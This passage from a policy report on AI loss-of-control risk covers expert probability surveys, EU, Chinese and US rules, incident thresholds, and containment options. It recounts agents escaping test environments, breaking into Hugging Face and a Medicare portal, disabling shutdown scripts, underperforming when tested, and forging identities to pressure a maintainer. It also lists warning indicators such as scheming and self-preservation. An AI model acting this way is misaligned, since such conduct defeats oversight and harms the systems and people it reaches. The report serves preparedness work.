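The survey puts unemployment in a separate category with inequality. Experts gave that category an 11% chance of catastrophic harm with pragmatic mitigations, slightly more than they gave misalignment. Including job losses could therefore greatly inflate an estimate for loss of control.

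*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's summary of the study, reports that the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. "Information" includes telecommunications and data processing, so this fits the idea that much of the damage would come through networks and payments. However, the experts were judging all AI risks, including disinformation and fraud, not only loss of control.

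The Delphi study's figure of about 17% for misalignment falls within the Australian stress test's range of 10–20%, but the Delphi study's financial threshold is more than 7,000 times the stress test's moderate level. If both groups had been estimating the same kind of event, the Delphi figure should have been much lower.

Part of the explanation is that the Delphi experts considered harm anywhere in the world. A risk could also reach the top level in more ways. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, lists ten types of harm, including lost privacy and damage to democracy, and told experts to use whichever reached the highest level. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few high estimates can pull above the median. If nine experts give a risk a 5% chance and a tenth gives it 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe.

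### Who answered, and who paid

Participants in the Delphi study needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. People who think AI is mostly harmless are unlikely to spend two years studying its dangers. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Most of the other participants seem to have come through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Participants chose which risks they were qualified to rate, which may have raised the estimates further, since people often specialise in what worries them.

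Choosing specialists is still defensible, because they know the most about how such systems fail. Saeri and colleagues say they wanted people who could distinguish between 24 technical risks. They also acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%, but they were considering about 800 million deaths, so the difference is weak evidence of who is right. Saeri and colleagues think their results are within a factor of ten of comparable forecasts. That is reassuring for a question this uncertain, but dividing 17% by ten gives 1.7%, which would lower the British score from 4 to 3.

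The two surveys are not independent evidence. Alexander Saeri, who led the Delphi study, contributed to the Australian stress test. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, who led the stress test, co-authored the Delphi study. So did Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who wrote one of the published definitions of loss of control. Many of the co-authors were also on the panel. This overlap is normal in a small field and doesn't suggest misconduct. But if the field overestimates the danger, a second survey of it will probably produce an overestimate too.

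Good Ancestors also has a stake in the results. It campaigns for an Australian AI Act and helps to organise Australians for AI Safety, which publicised the survey as evidence for such a law. In 2026 it used the finding that 78–93% of experts considered government measures inadequate to argue for compulsory incident reporting. Campaigners can run fair surveys, and this one included results that did not support a dramatic message, such as the fairly low likelihood it gave to loss of control. Its choice of threats and wording still deserves more scrutiny than if a statistics office had run it.

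The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study, and two of its employees co-wrote it. The bank reviewed the design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. A bank that uses other companies' AI might welcome the conclusion that developers and governments bear most of the responsibility for AI risks, but it has a less obvious reason to want a particular estimate for misalignment.

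### No record of past events

No national emergency of this kind has occurred, so nobody can check the surveys' figures against past events. The House of Lords Library calls both the likelihood and the impact of loss of control uncertain. Saeri and colleagues say that estimates for misalignment and dangerous capabilities are especially hard to calibrate, whereas those for cybercrime can be based on real cases.

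The absence of disasters is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance were 4.4%, the top of the stress test's range, three years would pass without an event about 87% of the time. At a yearly chance of 2.1%, that rises to 94%. It would take about 67 uneventful years to rule out a yearly chance of 4.4% with 95% confidence, and the technology will change in that time.

Smaller incidents are more useful, but they do not provide a rate either. Using the attack on Hugging Face to estimate the chance of a national emergency would require knowing how many similar tests took place, how many escapes nobody noticed, and how often an escape turns into something much worse. Both surveys were completed before that attack, so their figures do not reflect what experts learned from it.

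The Delphi study's confidence intervals show how much its averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. For dangerous capabilities, the average is 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. If all the experts share the same mistaken assumption, surveying more of them would narrow the interval without making the average more accurate.

### Using the numbers in a register

The surveys are most useful for deciding whether to assess loss of control. Specialists put its likelihood thousands of times above the old British minimum, so it is hard to dismiss as too unlikely. This holds whether the estimate used is 2% or 4% a year, and even if the specialists are badly wrong.

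The figures are much less reliable for ranking loss of control against other emergencies. Neil Thompson, a co-author of the Delphi study, says in MIT Sloan's press release that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable. They would, but their engineers can test components and study past accidents, while the AI figures summarise opinions. A government could reasonably demand strong precautions based on those opinions without claiming to know that AI is more dangerous than a nuclear power station.

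Multiplying likelihood by damage would be particularly misleading. A 10–20% chance of losing A$20 million is an expected loss of A$2–4 million. The same chance of losing A$20 billion, the stress test's catastrophic threshold, is an expected loss of A$2–4 billion. A finance ministry would act very differently on these two figures, and it could not determine from the survey which is more accurate.

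British likelihood scores are also too coarse to show whether precautions are working. In the Delphi study, pragmatic mitigations cut the estimated chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment from about 17% to 9%. A register entry based on those figures would have a likelihood score of 4 with or without the mitigations.

A better entry would give separate likelihoods for different amounts of damage, as insurers do for storms. Officials could ask experts for the chance of a loss of control that costs the country more than £100 million, more than £1 billion and more than £10 billion. The answers would still be opinions, but nobody could pair the likelihood of the smallest event with the damage from the largest. Publishing the spread of answers would show how much the overall estimates depend on a few very worried or very relaxed experts.

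Officials could also reduce the guesswork by breaking a scenario into steps. Chin maps the steps from hazard to harm for both sudden and gradual loss of control. For an escaped model, an assessor might estimate how likely the model is to get out of a test and, if it does, how likely it is to find enough computing power, survive attempts to remove it, and reach a hospital or payments network. Researchers can test some of these steps in experiments.

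For the steps that nobody can test, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty. Planners could compare an escaped model that engineers remove in a day with one that keeps running for three weeks. If hospitals need the same paper records and backup systems in both cases, the government can fund them before experts agree on a probability.

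## Loss of control in other countries' frameworks and laws

Since 2023, British officials have been working out where loss of control belongs on their lists of national risks. Other governments have mostly dealt with it by regulating AI developers. The European Union, China, California and New York have all named it in a law, code or official framework. A company may have to estimate the risk, publish a safety plan or report an incident within days. Far fewer rules cover what the government should do after it receives a report.

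### The European Union

The EU has the most detailed duties. Its AI Act is binding, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with part of it. Companies that haven't signed the Code must show this by other means (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). According to Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. X signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers loss of control, and Meta did not sign.

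Signatories must assess four risks for every model the chapter covers, even if they doubt that the model poses them. Loss of control is one. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and large-scale manipulation. The procedure is similar to that for an entry in the British register, except that the company does the scoring:

1. The company writes scenarios for how people might lose control of the model.
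2. It gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number, a position on a grid or a word such as "critical".
3. It compares the model with risk tiers based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do.
4. It allows a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes any further with the model.

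The tiers are the strictest part of these rules. For some other risks, a company can use a different test of what is acceptable, but for loss of control it must base tiers on the abilities that would worry it, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers unaided. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier that any of them has reached so far. Emergency planners would find these dates very useful, but the company sends them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules.

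The Code came out a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, yet its list of possible causes fits that incident well. The list includes the ability to evade human oversight, a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and weak security around the model. The Code also counts AI models among the "insider threats" that a company must guard against.

However, the Code sets no maximum chance of losing control. Each company defines its own risk tiers and explains why they keep the risk acceptable, so two companies could estimate the same risk for similar models, but only one might go ahead. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports an open letter in which three civil society groups say that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify those declarations.

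A company must normally have independent evaluators test its model, and must give the AI Office a report on the model by the day of its release. It can take up to 15 more working days if it sends a shorter report first and the office thinks it is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months unless little has changed. Incidents have much shorter deadlines:

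- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment.

These deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI had documented its agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal by 12 August 2026 but took another 29 days to tell the Australian agency. If the portal had been European and the breach serious enough, OpenAI should have reported it to the AI Office by 17 August. But no deadline could have made OpenAI report the break-in in the weeks before the company discovered it.

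### How the EU checks

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can demand documents, test models itself, order changes and issue fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. On 20 July, the Commission adopted rules on how the office can get access to a model for testing (summarised by the law firm Sorainen, 2026).

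The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is a small team to check some of the world's richest companies, although few companies develop the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes two other sources of help, a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel through which employees can report violations. Employees' reports could be especially valuable for loss of control. OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before the July attack that outsiders could not have seen.

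The office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. If a company's answers are inadequate, the office can test the model itself.

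The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public. The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

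Any such case may depend on whether the AI Act applies to models that a company is still testing, since the summer's incidents began during testing. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On that reading, a company comes under the rules only after its precautions have failed. The Code is stricter because signatories promise to assess risks throughout development. But it is only a way of showing compliance with the Act, so that promise may be hard to enforce if a court decides the Act does not cover testing.

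The duties attached to loss of control mainly concern the active kind. The EU rules most relevant to the passive kind require human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets state benefits. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### China

China includes loss of control in official guidance and lists AI in its national emergency plan, but the two are not closely connected. The guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, first published in September 2024. The 2025 edition made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The third edition came out on 14 September 2026, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee prepared it under the guidance of China's internet regulator.

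TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people use it, and wider effects on society. Loss of control is relevant to all three. A model that deceives its testers or refuses instructions is an inherent risk. An agent that starts attacking computers to finish a legitimate task is a risk of use. AI escaping human control altogether is an effect on society. The preface also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control how fast it develops.

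The new edition draws on real incidents without naming the companies. One passage describes models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of a test environment to attack outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests.

The South Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (OhmyNews) describes the framework's advice on managing agents. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk actions. When an organisation retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's passwords and stop anything the agent has left running. OpenAI was late to discover a copy still running in July, which suggests that the last step matters.

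TC260's framework also has five levels for grading risks, based on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. This may work well for a hospital chatbot, but an unreleased model has no public users, so its grade would depend almost entirely on its intelligence. It is also hard to tell how much priority loss of control has, because the framework covers so many subjects, including ideological security and foreign export controls on chips.

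Zhang and colleagues describe the first two editions as non-binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, still thought the second might become a basis for policy, partly because leading laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei had helped write it. In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued a more formal policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over decisions. China has also begun drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents.

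Chinese developers often publish their models for anyone to download, which makes some of these duties hard to carry out. A developer can block an agent on its own servers but not on someone else's. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from such models and that the developer cannot repair every copy. The Standard reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a UK AI Security Institute test environment in August 2026.

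China's emergency system is older and much more general. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as something that needs monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, but describe no official scenario for an escaped model of the kind a British department would have to write.

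TC260's emergency guidelines for generative AI, issued in September 2025, come closer to a usable plan. They define four levels of severity and apply the same four phases that China uses for other emergencies: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues think current measures mainly concern harmful content and ordinary security. They want regulators to make developers test for catastrophic risks and decide in advance what they will do if a model becomes too capable. They compare these requirements to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes. The requirements would strengthen prevention and monitoring, but a plan for response and recovery would still be necessary.

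### The United States

In the United States, AI developers' legal duties come mostly from state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to evade the company's control, and what the company will do if it finds them. Companies must also assess catastrophic risks from using models internally, which makes the law clearer than the EU's about unreleased models.

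Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15-day reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services, which also prepares for earthquakes and wildfires. California's law therefore connects loss of control to emergency planning more directly than the EU's does. But the office may not hear about many early warnings, because the law's definition usually excludes incidents that injure nobody.

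New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU could fine a company with yearly sales of $20 billion up to $600 million, so New York's penalty is a much weaker deterrent for a large developer.

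Illinois has gone further on outside checks with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company actually runs the monitoring it describes in its safety framework, and such a check would have been useful at OpenAI before July.

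There is no comparable federal law. Stix and colleagues note that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy assess how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. The bill would also allow developers to release an advanced system only if they take part in the department's tests. It will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

The main federal measure is an executive order of 2 June 2026, which focuses on security. According to the National Law Review, developers are to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order also sets up classified tests and a voluntary process for choosing those partners, and states that it does not create a permit system. The same article reports that developers had to withdraw some models on national security grounds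 in June and July, so the order may be stronger in practice than it sounds.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main duty | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforced since August 2026 | Assess loss of control and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | AI Office and, normally, independent evaluators |
| China's policy on AI agents | Issued in May 2026 | Improve detection, blocking and recovery | Security assessments and outside testing |
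| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | State officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster reports | State officials |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar, with audits | Independent auditors from 2028 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | Take part in federal tests before release | Department of Energy |
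| Executive order of 2 June | Issued in June 2026 | Give the government early access | Classified federal tests |

The states' laws could still change. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at state AI laws, although Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them would generally take an act of Congress.

### National risk assessments

Most of these measures are separate from the lists of risks that emergency planners use. EU law, for example, requires every member state to assess its disaster risks at least every three years, but a company's reports on loss of control go to the EU's AI Office. An agency preparing for blackouts or hospital failures may never see them. Australia publishes no national risk assessment.

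The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* helps explain why some countries are more likely than others to plan for a new danger. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, used documents, a questionnaire and interviews with officials to study how four of its members handle risks that are highly uncertain, cross borders and affect many systems at once. Loss of control fits that description, although the study is about emerging risks in general.

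| Country | Who looks for new risks | How often they review them | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Two departments, in separate assessments | Every year for strategic risks, every three years for emergencies | A lead department for each risk |
| Israel | One emergency authority, using assessments from several agencies | Periodically, with ministries adjusting priorities each year | All ministries, which the national assessment legally binds |
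| South Korea | A dedicated centre | Twice a year | National and local government, through their safety plans |
| United States | Separate agencies with their own methods | It varies | Responsibility is divided among agencies |

A country is more likely to notice a new risk if someone is responsible for looking for it. After the 2022 crowd crush in Itaewon, a district of Seoul, South Korea set up a centre that searches data for new hazards. A committee of outside experts and officials classifies them. Ireland consults the public and academics, but the OECD warns that splitting the work between two departments, with no dedicated institution, could leave overlaps or gaps. Loss of control could easily appear in one Irish assessment and not the other, because it is both a long-term strategic question and a possible emergency.

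How often a country reviews its list of risks matters more for AI than for most hazards. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every five months, it would more than double between South Korean reviews and grow about 150-fold between Irish emergency assessments. Ireland could catch the change sooner through its annual strategic review, but only if the findings reach emergency planners.

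All four countries find it hard to turn a warning into action. An American official told the OECD that leaders may not want responsibility for a risk if no money comes with it. Ireland gives each risk a lead department but has no standard procedure for risks that several departments share. Israel has the strongest answer. Its ministries have to plan for common scenarios even when the danger is outside their usual responsibilities, so a health ministry could not ignore an escaped AI model on the grounds that AI was another ministry's responsibility. Israel's security situation gives it unusual reasons to accept such a system, so other countries might find it hard to copy.

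The OECD presents Britain's AI Risk Register as an example of good practice. The science department set up a team in autumn 2023 to keep the register and track AI risks across security, the economy and society. This helps Britain identify risks, but it has the same difficulty as the OECD's four countries because the departments that keep hospitals and benefit payments going plan from a different register.

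Exercises could help because departments have to work out who would do what. The OECD found that few of the countries it studied regularly rehearse emerging risks. Israel runs frequent exercises and South Korea has tried some with new hazards, but Ireland had no regular ones. The study covers too few countries to show that any of these arrangements improves preparation, and the OECD wants more case studies before anyone generalises from it.

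### The Manchester Compact and other proposals

An AI agent in one country can attack computers in another within minutes, so national rules can only partly protect a country. Australia had no authority over the American company whose agent broke into the Medicare portal. In Uuk's newsletter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, warns that such incidents are often international and likely to happen again.

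Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate an AI agreement called the Manchester Compact. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to sign it at a summit in November 2027 and to ensure human control "at every level" of AI development (Associated Press, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and using AI for good.

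President Trump has rejected international guardrails for AI, writing in September 2026 that the only ones it needs are "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His position is a serious obstacle to agreeing on guardrails through the G20, because the G20 works by consensus and most of the leading AI companies are American. The US government also spends little on testing AI. The Associated Press puts the US AI institute's yearly budget at about $10 million, around an eighth of its British counterpart's.

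The EU hopes that the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 will make a global pact easier to reach. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU has renewed its push for one since the election. Congress could pass bills on AI safety, but Trump could veto them, and Congress cannot sign the pact in his place. European leaders expect progress to take time.

China says it supports international rules. After the third edition of its framework came out, a foreign ministry spokesperson called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). But China wants the United Nations to lead, while Britain is working through the G20. Canada has proposed creating an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Cyprus Mail reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of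 the Bank of England, has called for more cooperation on testing new models. Such cooperation could begin without a new institution.

A general promise to keep humans in control would probably be the easiest part of the Manchester Compact to sign but the hardest to check, because governments do not agree on what losing control means. A duty to warn other countries about incidents would be narrower and much easier to check. If governments had agreed on a five-day deadline and a contact point in each country, Australia could have learned of the Medicare breach by mid-August.

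## Detecting and responding to a loss of control

A law can require an AI company to report an incident within days, but somebody then has to act on the report. A government facing a loss of control would have to notice it, decide whether it was an emergency, contain the AI system and help the country recover. Most proposals for how to do this come from research institutes. According to the House of Lords Library, the British government commissioned one of the first, the 2025 RAND report by Somani and colleagues. A second RAND publication, from October 2025, outlines the institutions and rules that a response plan would need. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, who summarises it in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, has since proposed a more detailed framework.

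### Noticing

Somani and colleagues found that detection depends mostly on AI developers, who test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, with few independent checks. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download and modify, there may be nobody monitoring it. The RAND report recommends that governments and developers agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control, and that governments track large computing resources. In Britain, the AI Security Institute and the science department's Central AI Risk Function would be the obvious places to send a warning, but much of the evidence would be in a company's records.

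Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method from intelligence agencies. During the Cold War, analysts listed in advance the signs that an attack would produce, such as troop movements, and then watched for them. For AI, an "indicator" is a behaviour that could signal a coming loss of control, and an "indication" is documented evidence that a system has behaved that way. There are seven indicators:

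- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to comply.
- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users, or influencing operators to get around controls.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, tools or data beyond what the system is allowed.
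- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation.
- **Drift:** gradually becoming less aligned, which could include changes a system makes to itself.

The warning level depends on where these behaviours appear and how often. At level 1, they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same behaviour. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different uses, or two indicators in one system. Signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, and measurable harm. At level 5, controls no longer work.

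The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applied this scale to three sets of incidents in August: the attack on Hugging Face, the break-ins by Anthropic's models during testing, and unsanctioned actions by agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. In the worst British case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

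The institute rated the incidents at level 2. Yet it found three indicators in the British case alone. Its scale lists such a finding as a sign of level 4 but does not make clear whether one sign is enough for that rating. If a government had tied emergency measures to these levels, officials could have spent the first day arguing about the rating.

The incidents also came to light in different ways. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI-based defences. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which were affected. The earliest dated from April, roughly three months before the company disclosed them. A government that relies only on developers' reports could therefore learn of an incident late, so it would be useful to give victims somewhere to report a suspicious agent too.

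Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that future systems may escape control in ways nobody has foreseen, that a system may already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. The list also has a gap in covering passive loss of control. All seven indicators describe what an AI system does, so a benefits office whose staff had stopped reading the system's recommendations might never trigger one.

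### Deciding that it is an emergency

According to Somani and colleagues, there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and developers' safety frameworks handle escalation differently. Senior officials faced this problem in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three such exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, to launch large-scale cyber attacks.

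Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer told them. The government had also funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting its own failure. The scenario was about misuse, not loss of control, but ministers would have to settle much the same questions in either case.

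Officials might not know whether they are facing a loss of control or an attack by another state. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran an exercise four times with participants acting as members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyber attack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Participants wanted to deter China from further action, including around Taiwan, if it was responsible, but wanted its help to lock down networks if the attacker was an uncontrolled AI agent. They considered it very difficult to do both.

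The attack on Hugging Face raised the same question on a much smaller scale. The company disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in, but the public did not learn until 21 July that the models involved were OpenAI's. Five days is quick for an investigation, but it would be a long time to wait for a government that suspected another country.

Participants in the American exercise found some steps worth taking whoever was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted the United States and China to set up a back channel before any crisis. But the organisers told them halfway through that AI agents had caused the attack, so the exercise shows what people might do once they know the cause, not how they would find it out. Smith and colleagues report that 17 of the 50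 participants were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

In Britain, the decision would probably go through COBR, the government's system of emergency meetings. The UK government formed a COBR Directorate in 2025 by merging its teams for long-term resilience and short-term crisis management. The directorate monitors risks and coordinates the lead departments. The government is reviewing the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the legal framework for responding to crises, and has asked for views on it. The review is a good opportunity to decide what powers ministers should have over an AI system that its operator cannot stop.

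The most useful thresholds would be based on facts that officials could establish within hours. For example, a developer might have to call the government if it could not account for every running copy of a model, if its first attempt to stop the model failed, or if the model had entered the network of an essential service. OpenAI would have met the first condition in July, when it missed a running copy during its clean-up. That was far from a national emergency, so meeting a threshold should prompt a discussion with officials rather than an automatic shutdown.

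### Containing the system

An AI system is easier to contain if its access was limited from the start. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet understand well enough which abilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control. They focus instead on three things people can change now. The deployment context is what people use the system for and where. Its affordances are the means it has of affecting the world, such as software tools or an internet connection. Its permissions are what it is authorised to do.

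A benefits office could apply this advice by letting an AI agent recommend payments but not make them. If the agent went wrong, staff could block its recommendations without stopping payments that people had already approved. The departments and companies that use AI can make such decisions without waiting for its developers. However, this does not help an organisation when a model it never chose to use breaks into its network.

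Gruetzemacher proposes two kinds of response to active incidents. The first is for an "accidental" loss of control, which results from how AI systems interact or from people's dependence on them. It uses circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people agree on in advance and can quickly reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast. The second is for an "adversarial" loss of control, in which a system intentionally undermines human control. People should authorise increasingly severe measures one step at a time and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

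Gruetzemacher groups the measures into three classes:

| Class | What people restrict or shut down | Who decides | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre or similar site | Usually the developer or site operator | Mostly local |
| 1 | Cloud regions, parts of the network, autonomous robots | National authorities, often with other countries | Severe disruption of supply chains if it lasts for days |
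| 2 | Critical infrastructure, including power and production | The highest political level | Lost food, water and medical care, possibly for billions of people |

Circuit breakers are politically easy to introduce, and governments could start now. Preparing for the escalating measures would be much more contentious. It may also be hard to tell which kind of response an incident needs. Even after METR's investigation, people can reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI's agents had misaligned goals or were just too persistent. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how to recognise the difference during an incident. Until officials know which response is needed, it would be safer not to reset a circuit breaker just because the immediate problem has stopped.

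Governments may also lack the means to carry out the measures. Participants in the American exercise thought their government would struggle to shut down vehicles, robots and infrastructure selectively. They had no list of what to disconnect first and would have depended on the companies that made or ran the equipment, some of them foreign. British ministers, who cannot order a halt to a model's deployment, would depend on companies just as much.

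### What containment would cost

Gruetzemacher suggests that a government should use a class of measures once the damage from the AI system exceeds roughly the damage the measures would cause. The principle is sensible, but it matters whether officials count the damage so far or the damage they expect.

For example, suppose that cutting off a group of data centres for two days would cost £600 million and would stop an escaped model completely. The model does £50 million of damage on the first day, and the daily damage doubles each day after that. If ministers wait until the total damage exceeds the cost of the shutdown, they will act at the end of the fourth day, when the damage has reached £750 million. The shutdown then brings the total to £1.35 billion. Acting at the end of the first day would have kept the total to £650 million.

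But early action is wasteful if the alarm is false. If waiting until the fourth day would expose a false alarm, the early shutdown is cheaper on average only when the alarm has at least a 46% chance of being real:

600 + 50p = 1,350p, so p = 600 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 0.46

Deciding whether to act early or wait means comparing the average cost of each, in millions of pounds. A quick and reliable way to check an alarm would therefore be very valuable. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, although its most drastic measures require very high confidence.

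The calculation also assumes that the shutdown works, which is much less likely if a system has spread widely. Class 1 measures can stop a system only if it depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. In the American exercise, many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once uncontrolled agents had spread around the world.

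Openly published models pose a related problem, because a government cannot make a company recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Halfway through the European exercises, a competitor released a free, downloadable model that was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safeguards. Shamir and colleagues report that this removed officials' leverage over the first developer.

Containment can still be worthwhile if it aims to limit the damage rather than eliminate every copy of a model. A downloaded model does nothing until somebody runs it, and much of the specialised hardware that the largest models need is in data centres with known owners. Cloud companies could refuse to run a dangerous model, and hospitals and banks could strengthen their defences against it. Smaller models that run on ordinary computers would be much harder to restrict in this way.

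Any serious attempt would need several countries to act together. Officials in the European exercises found that international negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun, so governments would have to agree beforehand on whom to contact and what each would do. The class 2 measures are a very poor substitute for such an agreement, because a country that cut off its own power would do itself enormous harm while copies of the AI kept running elsewhere.

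### Recovering

Gruetzemacher recommends removing the threat before lifting the containment measures, because otherwise the incident may begin again, as it did when OpenAI restarted its tests in July. After an accidental loss of control, operators could first restart systems in a restricted "safe mode" and check them. After an adversarial one, they might never be certain that every copy of the AI was gone.

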